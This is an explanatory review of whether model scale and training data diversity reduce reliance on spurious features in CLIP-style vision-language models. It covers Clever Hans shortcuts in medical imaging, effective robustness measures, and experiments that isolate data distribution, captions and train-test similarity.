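# Whether scale and data diversity reduce spurious structure in foundation model representations

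## Contrastive vision-language models and their spurious features

Contrastive vision-language models are neural networks that learn to match images with their accompanying text. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, though researchers now also use the name for the general method. CLIP learns from hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs gathered from the web, without hand-made class labels, and can then sort images into categories that a user describes in words. But the objects named in captions often appear alongside other features, such as snow in photos of polar bears or printed brand names in photos of products. A model that relies on these associations can classify most images correctly but fail on images where they don't hold. It is unclear how much this problem shrinks as models and datasets grow.

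An example comes from chest X-rays. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, took PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect COVID-19. They had merged two sources of scans: a large, uniform set of negatives from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a smaller GitHub collection from many places that held both positives and negatives. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, and made no mistakes at all on the NIH scans. On the GitHub scans it flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it. (Only 25 test images stand behind that 40%, so the exact rate is shaky.)

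Splitting the similarity between two scans into contributions from pairs of image regions showed that scans of COVID-19 patients scored as similar because of the written annotations on them. Most negatives in the training data were NIH scans, which had their own, fairly uniform marks. GitHub negatives lacked those marks, and the classifier often labeled them positive.

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small unintended cues from its handler. The X-ray study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Announcing the publication, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute of several of the study's authors, warned that such a flaw can spread to every specialised model that others build on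 the same foundation model.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The training code rescales both vectors to length one, so their dot product is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs; Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the original CLIP paper, used 32,768 at a time. Comparing every image in the batch with every caption gives an $N \times N$ grid of similarities, and only the $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss pushes those entries up relative to the others:

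$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $v_j$ is the vector of caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a learned temperature that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to image $i$'s own caption among all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to caption $i$'s own image among all images. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,768 candidates would have a loss of about 10.4, and the loss would approach zero as the model became certain of every correct match.

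Any visual detail that helps the model identify the right caption lowers the contrastive loss, whether it is a dog, a lawn or a watermark, because the loss has no term specific to objects.

Once a model can score how well a text fits a picture, it can classify without further training. The user writes one short text per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model assigns the image to the class whose text vector is most similar. This is zero-shot classification. The code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* has a three-class example: the image is a diagram of the CLIP method, and the texts are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The code multiplies each cosine similarity $s_c$ by 100 and converts the results into probabilities:

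$$p_c=\frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}$$

The texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" get probabilities of 0.9928, 0.0042 and 0.0030. The ratios between them imply that the image's cosine similarity to "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than to "a dog" and 0.058 higher than to "a cat", while the last two differ by only 0.0034. Small differences in similarity can therefore produce large differences in probability, so a background or a printed word can change the answer by tilting the image's vector slightly towards the wrong text, without dominating it.

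### Data, representation and use

A spurious feature predicts the label or caption in the training data but does not make it true. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes such a feature as one that correlates with the label but has no causal relation to it. For example, a snowy background can predict the label "polar bear", but replacing the snow with sand would not change which animal is in the image.

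Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and a company name on the side of a truck is good evidence for that task because the caption may well contain the name. The name is spurious when the task is to identify the type of truck. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's sensitivity to text and faces to the usefulness of such details for matching images with captions.

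The claim that a model "has" a spurious feature can mean that the data contains the spurious correlation, that the encoder represents the feature, or that the model uses the feature to make a prediction. Only the last is a spurious dependency, and each of the three needs its own evidence.

A second experiment in the same study provides all of this evidence. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has eight classes of truck, and some of its garbage-truck pictures carry a text logo in the lower left corner, so the logo is correlated with that class. Kauffmann and colleagues pasted such a logo into copies of the truck pictures and mapped the vectors of originals and copies. With CLIP the two sets formed separate clusters, so the encoder clearly represents the logo. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone, showed no such separation.

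The evidence of use came from a classifier trained on CLIP's vectors. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when every test image got the logo, and 55.1% of CLIP's errors were now trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, against less than 15% for the other models. When the researchers removed five text-sensitive feature maps from an early layer of the encoder, accuracy on the logo images returned to 85.0%. This is about as good as such evidence gets, since the trucks stayed the same and only the logo, or the encoder's response to it, changed. (In the related typographic attack, someone adds a misleading word so that the model names the word and not the object.)

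The classifier in this experiment learned the damaging correlation from ImageNet. CLIP's web data had only taught the encoder to represent text. A larger or cleaner web dataset could make the logo harder to recover from the encoder's vector, but it could not remove the logos from ImageNet.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, measure representation and use separately inside one model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few recognisable components, and estimate how far the image-text similarity $y$ would change if component $j$ dropped to zero:

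$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The activation $a_j$ measures how strongly the component is present, and $R_j$ measures how much it contributes to this answer. The two can diverge as models grow. The large ViT-H/14 model encoded over 20% more distinct concepts than the smaller ViT-B/16, but larger models were also better at distinguishing true members of a class from spurious look-alikes. Encoding more concepts, some of them irrelevant, did not make the models depend on them more.

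The effect of spurious features on predictions also depends on the method used to classify the image vectors. Dreyer and colleagues found that text prompts are more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on the same vectors, although prompts do worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the image. They also trained a linear classifier for skin lesions on the vectors of a dermatology version of CLIP. Adding a red hue to the images cut accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on all other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random noise along the "red" direction, leaving the encoder unchanged, the loss on melanomas shrank from about 21 points to about 5. Findings about zero-shot classification therefore do not necessarily hold for classifiers trained on top of CLIP, or vice versa.

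### What "scale" covers

Model scale is the number of parameters, which ranges from 63 million to 3.6 billion in the 194 public models that Sarridis and colleagues compared. Data scale is the number of distinct image-text pairs in the training set, which ranges from 13 million to 12.8 billion for those models. Published dataset sizes can overstate this number. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION-5B, nominally 5.85 billion pairs, contains an estimated 700 million duplicate images.

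Data diversity is how widely the training set varies in domains, styles, contexts and concepts, regardless of its size. A random half of a dataset has half the scale but nearly the same diversity, while a billion extra shop photographs would add a great deal of scale but little diversity. Curated data are selected or balanced by a stated rule, unlike a lightly filtered web crawl.

Recent CLIP models usually encode images with a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and treats each as one token. Patch size is part of the model's architecture. For a square image, the number of tokens is the square of the image's width divided by the patch's width, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 49 tokens with 32-pixel patches and 256 with 14-pixel patches. Smaller patches preserve more detail and leave the parameter count almost unchanged.

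Public checkpoints, the trained models released for download, tend to differ in several of these factors at once. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 means a larger network (B for base, L for large) and much smaller patches, and newer models often have better data as well. Comparing checkpoints can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a single factor. In the raw averages of Sarridis and colleagues, models with 14-pixel patches beat those with 32-pixel patches by 34.4 points on ImageNet. When they compared patches of 16 and 32 pixels in otherwise similar models, the average difference was 3.8 points. The patch sizes differ slightly between the two comparisons, but that can hardly explain the gap, so most of the 34 points must come from other differences between the models.

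A matched comparison changes one factor and holds the others fixed. To isolate model scale, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 groups of checkpoints that differ in the size of the vision transformer but share model family, training data, image resolution and patch size. These comparisons are a large improvement on raw correlations, but they are not an experiment, because the list of fixed factors does not include how long each model trained.

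Researchers who train their own models can make better-controlled comparisons. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. This let them train one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same pictures, so a difference between the models could not come from the pictures. However, half a million images is a tiny dataset by CLIP's standards.

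### The training sets

The same few datasets recur throughout this research, and several descend from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To build the LAION-5B dataset, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with some 50 billion images and their accompanying text, and used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each pair matched. They dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, and the filtering removed about 90% of the material. Models trained on LAION therefore inherit some of the original CLIP's criteria for a good match. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) summarises what is public about OpenAI's unreleased dataset.

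| Training set | What it is | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400M | About 400 million web pairs whose text matches one of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query | *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* |
| YFCC-15M | 15 million pairs that OpenAI's researchers selected from a collection of about 100 million Flickr items | Schuhmann and colleagues |
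| LAION-400M | An open set of the same size as OpenAI's, filtered with CLIP | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| LAION-2B | The 2.32 billion English pairs of LAION-5B | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| CommonPool | Unfiltered pools of candidate pairs for research on curation, up to 12.8 billion | Sarridis and colleagues |
| DataComp | Subsets of CommonPool that pass a filter based on CLIP scores | Sarridis and colleagues |
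| DFN | Pairs that a trained "data filtering network" rates as high in quality | Sarridis and colleagues |
| MetaCLIP | Common Crawl pairs balanced by metadata to imitate the distribution of OpenAI's set | Sarridis and colleagues |
| WebLI | Google's set of 10 billion pairs in 109 languages | Sarridis and colleagues |

The distinction between "filtered" and "curated" datasets is unclear. DataComp is considered curated and LAION usually is not, although both use CLIP scores to select data. MetaCLIP uses a different method, balancing the data across concepts, so a benefit from one kind of curation may not carry over to another.

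### Accuracy drop and worst-group accuracy

Accuracy drop is accuracy on ordinary test images minus accuracy on images where the spurious feature is absent or misleading. Researchers also use the term for the drop between any two test sets. Fang and colleagues report that on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points and OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

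Worst-group accuracy starts by dividing the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups; a further two-valued feature makes eight. If $D_g$ is the set of images in group $g$ and $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$ with true label $y$, then

$$\text{WGA}=\min_g \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

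In words, it is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives figures for an OpenAI CLIP model on Waterbirds, a test that places water birds and land birds against both kinds of background:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Land bird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The unweighted average accuracy across the four cells is 87.0%, but worst-group accuracy is 70.1%, and accuracy for water birds drops by 18.2 points.

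The two measures, accuracy lost and accuracy remaining, can rank models differently. In the truck experiment, the pasted logo lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only 0.3 points and CLIP's by 4.5, but CLIP was still more accurate with the logo (80.5%) than SimCLR was without it (74.8%). A model with a small drop may still have mediocre accuracy. One correction for this is effective robustness, which measures how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds what baseline models with the same ordinary accuracy would reach.

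A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, at least when the two sets of test images are different photographs. CounterAnimal, for example, compares animals in common and unusual surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method that isolates the animal from its background, and the gaps for two strong CLIP models, around 10% and 6%, barely changed, so the background cannot fully explain them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the frame and confusion between similar species. Pasting a logo onto the same photograph of a truck avoids the problem, but the resulting image is artificial.

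## Training data as the source of CLIP's robustness

The best-supported explanation of CLIP's robustness is the distribution of its training data, meaning the kinds of pictures it contains. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, captions during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Only the distribution made a large difference. If this is right, more data of the same kind will make a model more accurate in general but do little else for it on unfamiliar images, while different data may help a lot. The conclusion depends on one measure, effective robustness, and on five test sets built around ImageNet.

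### Measuring effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually also more accurate on images collected in other ways. Comparing two models only on those other images therefore mixes robustness with general competence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two.

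They took 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet and plotted each one's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set. The points fell close to a straight line once both axes used the logit scale, which stretches accuracies near 0 and 1. This line is the baseline. It gives the shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ to expect from a model with ImageNet accuracy $x$:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\text{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

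The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its vertical distance from the baseline:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) gives a fitted baseline for average accuracy over five shifted test sets, with $w=0.76$ and $b=-1.49$. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model scores 68% on ImageNet and 60% on the shifted sets. The logit of 0.68 is 0.754, and $0.76\times0.754-1.49=-0.917$, so the baseline predicts an accuracy of about 29% on the shifted sets. The model's effective robustness is the difference, about 31 points. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's class labels scores 80% on ImageNet and 41% on the shifted sets, where the baseline predicts 39%, so its effective robustness is only about 2 points.

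OpenAI's CLIP models roughly halved the usual accuracy drop on the ImageNetV2 test set. Earlier models had not achieved gains this large. Of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, 86 had some feature meant to make them robust, such as special data augmentation. Almost none of these features helped consistently on natural shifts, meaning new but unmodified images. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception, but its best result on ImageNetV2 cut the accuracy drop only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

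### The five shifted test sets

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects against random backgrounds, in random rotations and from random viewpoints; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
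| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs, from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong |

ImageNetV2 is the subtlest of these. People do about equally well on it and on the original ImageNet, so a perfect model would show no drop in accuracy.

ImageNet-A behaves differently from the other test sets because its pictures were chosen for being misclassified by a ResNet-50. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score near chance. Above that level, Taori and colleagues found, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line can't fit the resulting "knee" in the plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, so Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their comparisons.

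### Training set size

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, so dataset size was an obvious possible explanation for its robustness. To test the effect of size, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the baseline for ImageNetV2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did the same with CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes. Models trained on 1% to 80% of the data followed the same line as models trained on the full dataset ($R^2=0.99$), and the pattern recurred in other domains, including satellite images.

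A simplified model by Miller and colleagues helps to explain this. Suppose there are two classes, and images are points in $d$ dimensions scattered around $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the class centres by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. (This $\beta$ is just a number, unrelated to the baseline.) For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the two accuracies are

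$$\text{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term in the second formula is ordinary accuracy, rescaled, and it produces the line. The second term depends on how well the classifier happens to line up with the shift. For a random direction this alignment is around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is close to zero when there are many dimensions. More training examples of the same kind increase the first term but carry no information about $\Delta$, so the model moves along the line. Pretraining on different data may carry such information, and can then lift the model above the line.

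Random subsampling separates volume from diversity because it reduces the amount of data but barely changes its diversity. If effective robustness stays the same after subsampling, volume alone isn't producing it.

Not every kind of diversity helps. Taori and colleagues also cut ImageNet from 1,000 classes to 500, 250 and 125, and effective robustness again stayed the same. A huge dataset doesn't guarantee a gain either. One ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2, while a different model that used the same dataset and trained partly on its own predictions reached +1.1. Training data therefore can't fully explain effective robustness in every case.

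Of the possible causes, Fang and colleagues tested dataset size least directly. They ruled it out by citing Taori and colleagues' subsampling experiments, which stop at ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Taori and colleagues themselves suggested that size might start to matter only once a dataset is large enough for ordinary accuracy to be nearly saturated.

### Captions during training

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues used ImageNet-Captions, their set of ImageNet pictures with the original Flickr text. They retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags using an early release of ImageNet that listed the web address of every image. The text contains the class name for 94% of the images.

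They then trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the captions and the same image encoder on the class labels. With all the images, the caption model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and the label model 48.7%, so a fair comparison requires label models trained on fewer images:

| Training | Share of images | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
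| Class labels | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Class labels | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The caption model does somewhat better on ObjectNet and worse on sketches. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model follow roughly the same trends, and that both are far less robust than OpenAI's models.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn language well, so the researchers started from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP model, which had already seen 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6%, or 38.3% with that encoder frozen, but effective robustness didn't improve. Replacing the captions with templates such as "a photo of a [class name]" raised accuracy to 50.5%, again without improving robustness.

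### Prompts and the contrastive loss

CLIP users can word the class names in many ways at test time. Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred variations on a trained model, changing the templates, synonyms and number of prompts, and surrounding the class names with random words. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy.

A model can gain effective robustness while getting worse on every test because the baseline is curved when plotted on ordinary axes. Take a model exactly on the baseline of Crabbé and colleagues, with 80% on ImageNet and 39% on the shifted sets. If it answers at random half the time, its accuracy falls to about 40% and 20%. The baseline predicts only 14% on the shifted sets for a model with 40% on ImageNet, so effective robustness rises by over 5 points. Fang and colleagues found that mixing in a random classifier reproduced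 the effect of the prompts. Effective robustness therefore needs to be read together with plain accuracy.

The contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three image-only methods that learn by comparing images or altered copies of them, showed little or no effective robustness after pretraining on ImageNet. Masked autoencoding, which has no contrastive loss and trains the model to fill in hidden parts of an image, did somewhat better but remained far below CLIP. Fang and colleagues have no explanation for that gain.

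### Changing the pictures

The positive evidence comes from YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection. CLIP does show extra robustness when trained on it, and Fang and colleagues tested whether a model could get the same benefit from the images with almost no language.

They began with an encoder trained with SimCLR on the YFCC images alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same image. They searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept only the images that matched exactly one class. The resulting dataset, YFCC-Classification, has 1,694,125 labelled images, 11.4% of the collection. The labels were very uneven, with a single image in one class and 280,351 in another. They then fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier on these labels.

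| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier used no language model, yet it came within about 2 points of CLIP on ImageNet and had similar effective robustness. Its labels still came from captions, but only through simple word matching. Fang and colleagues therefore argue that language helps indirectly, because captions make it easy to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

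Crabbé and colleagues report accuracies that allow a wider check. All the models below use a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last two columns are calculated with the baseline formula and rounded to whole points.

| Training data | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Baseline | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| ImageNet-Captions | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
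| YFCC-15M | 32% | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| Conceptual 12M | 36% | 27% | 13% | 14 |
| OpenAI's 400M | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 |

Conceptual 12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images, is smaller than YFCC-15M, but a model trained on it has twice the effective robustness of one trained on YFCC-15M. The two models may differ in training details, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that size isn't the main cause. It is less clear why one collection is better than another. A web crawl may contain more sketches and artwork, which would help directly on two of the five test sets.

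Fang and colleagues set model scale aside because the original CLIP paper had found that architecture and size did not affect robustness. Yet with the same formula, effective robustness rises from 21 points for OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 25 for ViT-B/32, 31 for ViT-B/16 and 38 for ViT-L/14. The two findings are compatible because, on logit axes, these models all lie near a single line about twice as steep as the baseline, so their vertical distance from the baseline grows with accuracy. Patch size also changes along this series, and the average includes ImageNet-A, where accuracy climbs steeply. The figures therefore don't show that adding parameters alone makes CLIP more robust.

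### Fine-tuning and the last stage of training

A pretrained encoder's robustness can depend on how someone turns it into a classifier. When Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell from 60% to 55%. Its effective robustness roughly halved, from 31 points to 15. Robustness can also fall when the encoder is left unchanged. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with 16 examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

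A likely reason is that training on a dataset teaches a model patterns that are useful mainly on that dataset. Miller and colleagues tested this without CLIP by applying models trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, whose classes ImageNet also covers, without further training. These models lost less accuracy on a new version of CIFAR-10 than models trained on CIFAR-10 itself, though they still lost some. Part of CLIP's advantage may therefore come from never having trained on ImageNet. This supports the emphasis on data, but the data used in the last training stage also matter.

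### When captions do help

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found a larger role for language, using a different measure. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, matching the training images, image encoder and augmentations as closely as they could. They then froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers on its vectors for 12 other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers and pets. This measures how useful the representation is for new tasks, without correcting for ordinary accuracy.

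On COCO, a set of about 120,000 images with careful human captions, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. Using all five available captions per image raised CLIP to 61.3%. On 100,000 Flickr images from YFCC, CLIP did much worse than SimCLR, averaging 34.7% to SimCLR's 55.5%. Flickr users seldom describe what is visible in their photos, and their wording varies a lot. Replacing the Flickr text with captions from BLIP, a captioning model, raised CLIP to 54.8% on the same images, and using five such captions per image raised it to 58.8%.

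A larger training set can make up for poor captions. Captions hurt performance on training sets below about 50,000 images for COCO and 500,000 for YFCC, but helped on larger ones. SimCLR gained little from additional images beyond a certain point, so it didn't catch up with CLIP.

These thresholds weaken the case against language supervision as a source of CLIP's robustness. ImageNet-Captions has Flickr text and fewer than 500,000 images, which puts it in or near the range where captions do harm, although its text is better than typical Flickr text because it usually names the object. The experiment with OpenAI's text encoder addresses part of this objection, and the YFCC experiment, with 15 million images, addresses more of it. Neither shows what captions would contribute at 400 million pairs.

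Santurkar and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that of Fang and colleagues, and both results can be true. Good captions can produce a more useful representation without making a model lose less accuracy under distribution shift than other models with the same starting accuracy.

### Whether ImageNet is a fair reference

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on a shifted test set with the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score, even though CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of reference test can change which models appear more robust. With ImageNet as the reference, CLIP models trained on YFCC appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet. With a reference test built from YFCC images,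 the ImageNet models appeared more robust. A model tends to score lower on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted set and the model appears unusually robust.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two reference tests, one for each training distribution:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

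On this measure, the average effective robustness of their YFCC models fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points, and that of their models trained on 15 million LAION pairs fell from 6.0 to zero. Some of this drop results from the fitting itself, because the same CLIP models were used to fit the formula. Downloaded models that were not used in the fit provide a better check. For those trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

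Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. Training data could still be the cause of CLIP's advantage, but CLIP does about as well on sketches and art as its accuracy on its own kind of data would predict, and there is little sign of an extra ability to handle new conditions. The ImageNet-based figure is still useful for choosing between an ImageNet classifier and CLIP for a particular set of pictures, but it is weak evidence that web data teach a model to generalise beyond that data. The two-reference method can't settle the matter for OpenAI's own models, because it requires a test set drawn from their unreleased training data.

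### Outlier features in robust encoders

Crabbé and colleagues looked for traces of robustness inside the models. They compared 39 models, including 16 robust zero-shot CLIP encoders and less robust counterparts with the same architectures. In many of the robust encoders, a few components of the final vector were far larger than the rest. The researchers call these outlier features, and detect them with kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest values are:

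$$\text{Kurtosis}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i^{(n)}-\mu^{(n)}}{\sigma^{(n)}}\right)^4$$

Here $h_i^{(n)}$ is component $i$ of the vector for image $n$, and $\mu^{(n)}$ and $\sigma^{(n)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of its $d$ components. Normally distributed components would give a value of 3. The models trained only on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions stayed near 3, while many robust CLIP models were far above it. The number of distinct concepts an encoder represented did not distinguish robust from non-robust models, since some non-robust caption models represented as many as robust ones.

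Outlier features are at best a marker of robustness. Some robust encoders lack them, and fine-tuning nearly removes them while leaving much of the effective robustness. In the ViT-B/32 version of CoCa, a related image-text model, fine-tuning cut kurtosis (a measure of outlier features) from 12.0 to 3.6 but effective robustness only from 24 points to 14. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that large, diverse training data produce both the outlier features and the robustness. Kurtosis is appealing in practice because anyone can compute it without images from the conditions in which the model will be used.

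### Beyond ImageNet-style shifts

CLIP's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar image. In the original CLIP paper, the model reaches only 88% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than a simple classifier trained on raw pixels. OpenAI's researchers searched the training set and found almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and mostly avoids it because its training data is so varied that few images are new to it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise finds that CLIP improves on standard models under natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

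The baseline can also break down. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. Spurious features can contribute to this, so effective robustness is least reliable in some of the cases where a spurious dependency does the most damage.

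Even where the baseline holds, these experiments don't measure reliance on any single spurious feature. A sketch removes colour, texture and usually the background at once, and ObjectNet changes background, rotation and viewpoint together. A model could score higher on either by relying less on one cue while relying just as much on another. The experiments also wouldn't detect reliance on the logo that led CLIP-based classifiers to mistake other trucks for garbage trucks, because none of the five test sets adds misleading text to its pictures.

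## Diversity, volume and exposure to the test domains

Varied training data could make a model more robust through invariance or exposure. A model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons might become invariant to style, meaning that it recognises a dog even in styles absent from its training set. Or it might have been exposed to so many drawings of dogs in training that drawings are no longer unfamiliar when it is tested on them. Both raise accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, but only invariance would help with other kinds of image that the model has not seen.

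Researchers can distinguish invariance from exposure by removing drawings from the training data and training again. A group in Tübingen did this in two ways, and the results seemed to support invariance the first time and exposure the second.

### Removing near copies of the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues measured how alike two images are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a near copy.

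That correlation doesn't prove much, since sketches with many lookalikes may just be easier. The researchers therefore made LAION as unlike the test images as ImageNet is. For each test image $t$, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image $x$ that was closer:

$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)\ \text{ for any test image } t$$

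They applied this rule to LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and trained a new ViT-B/32 on each pruned set. Training on LAION-200M instead of LAION-400M lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 48.6% | 43.2% | 11.08% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.6% | 68.3% | 5.99% |

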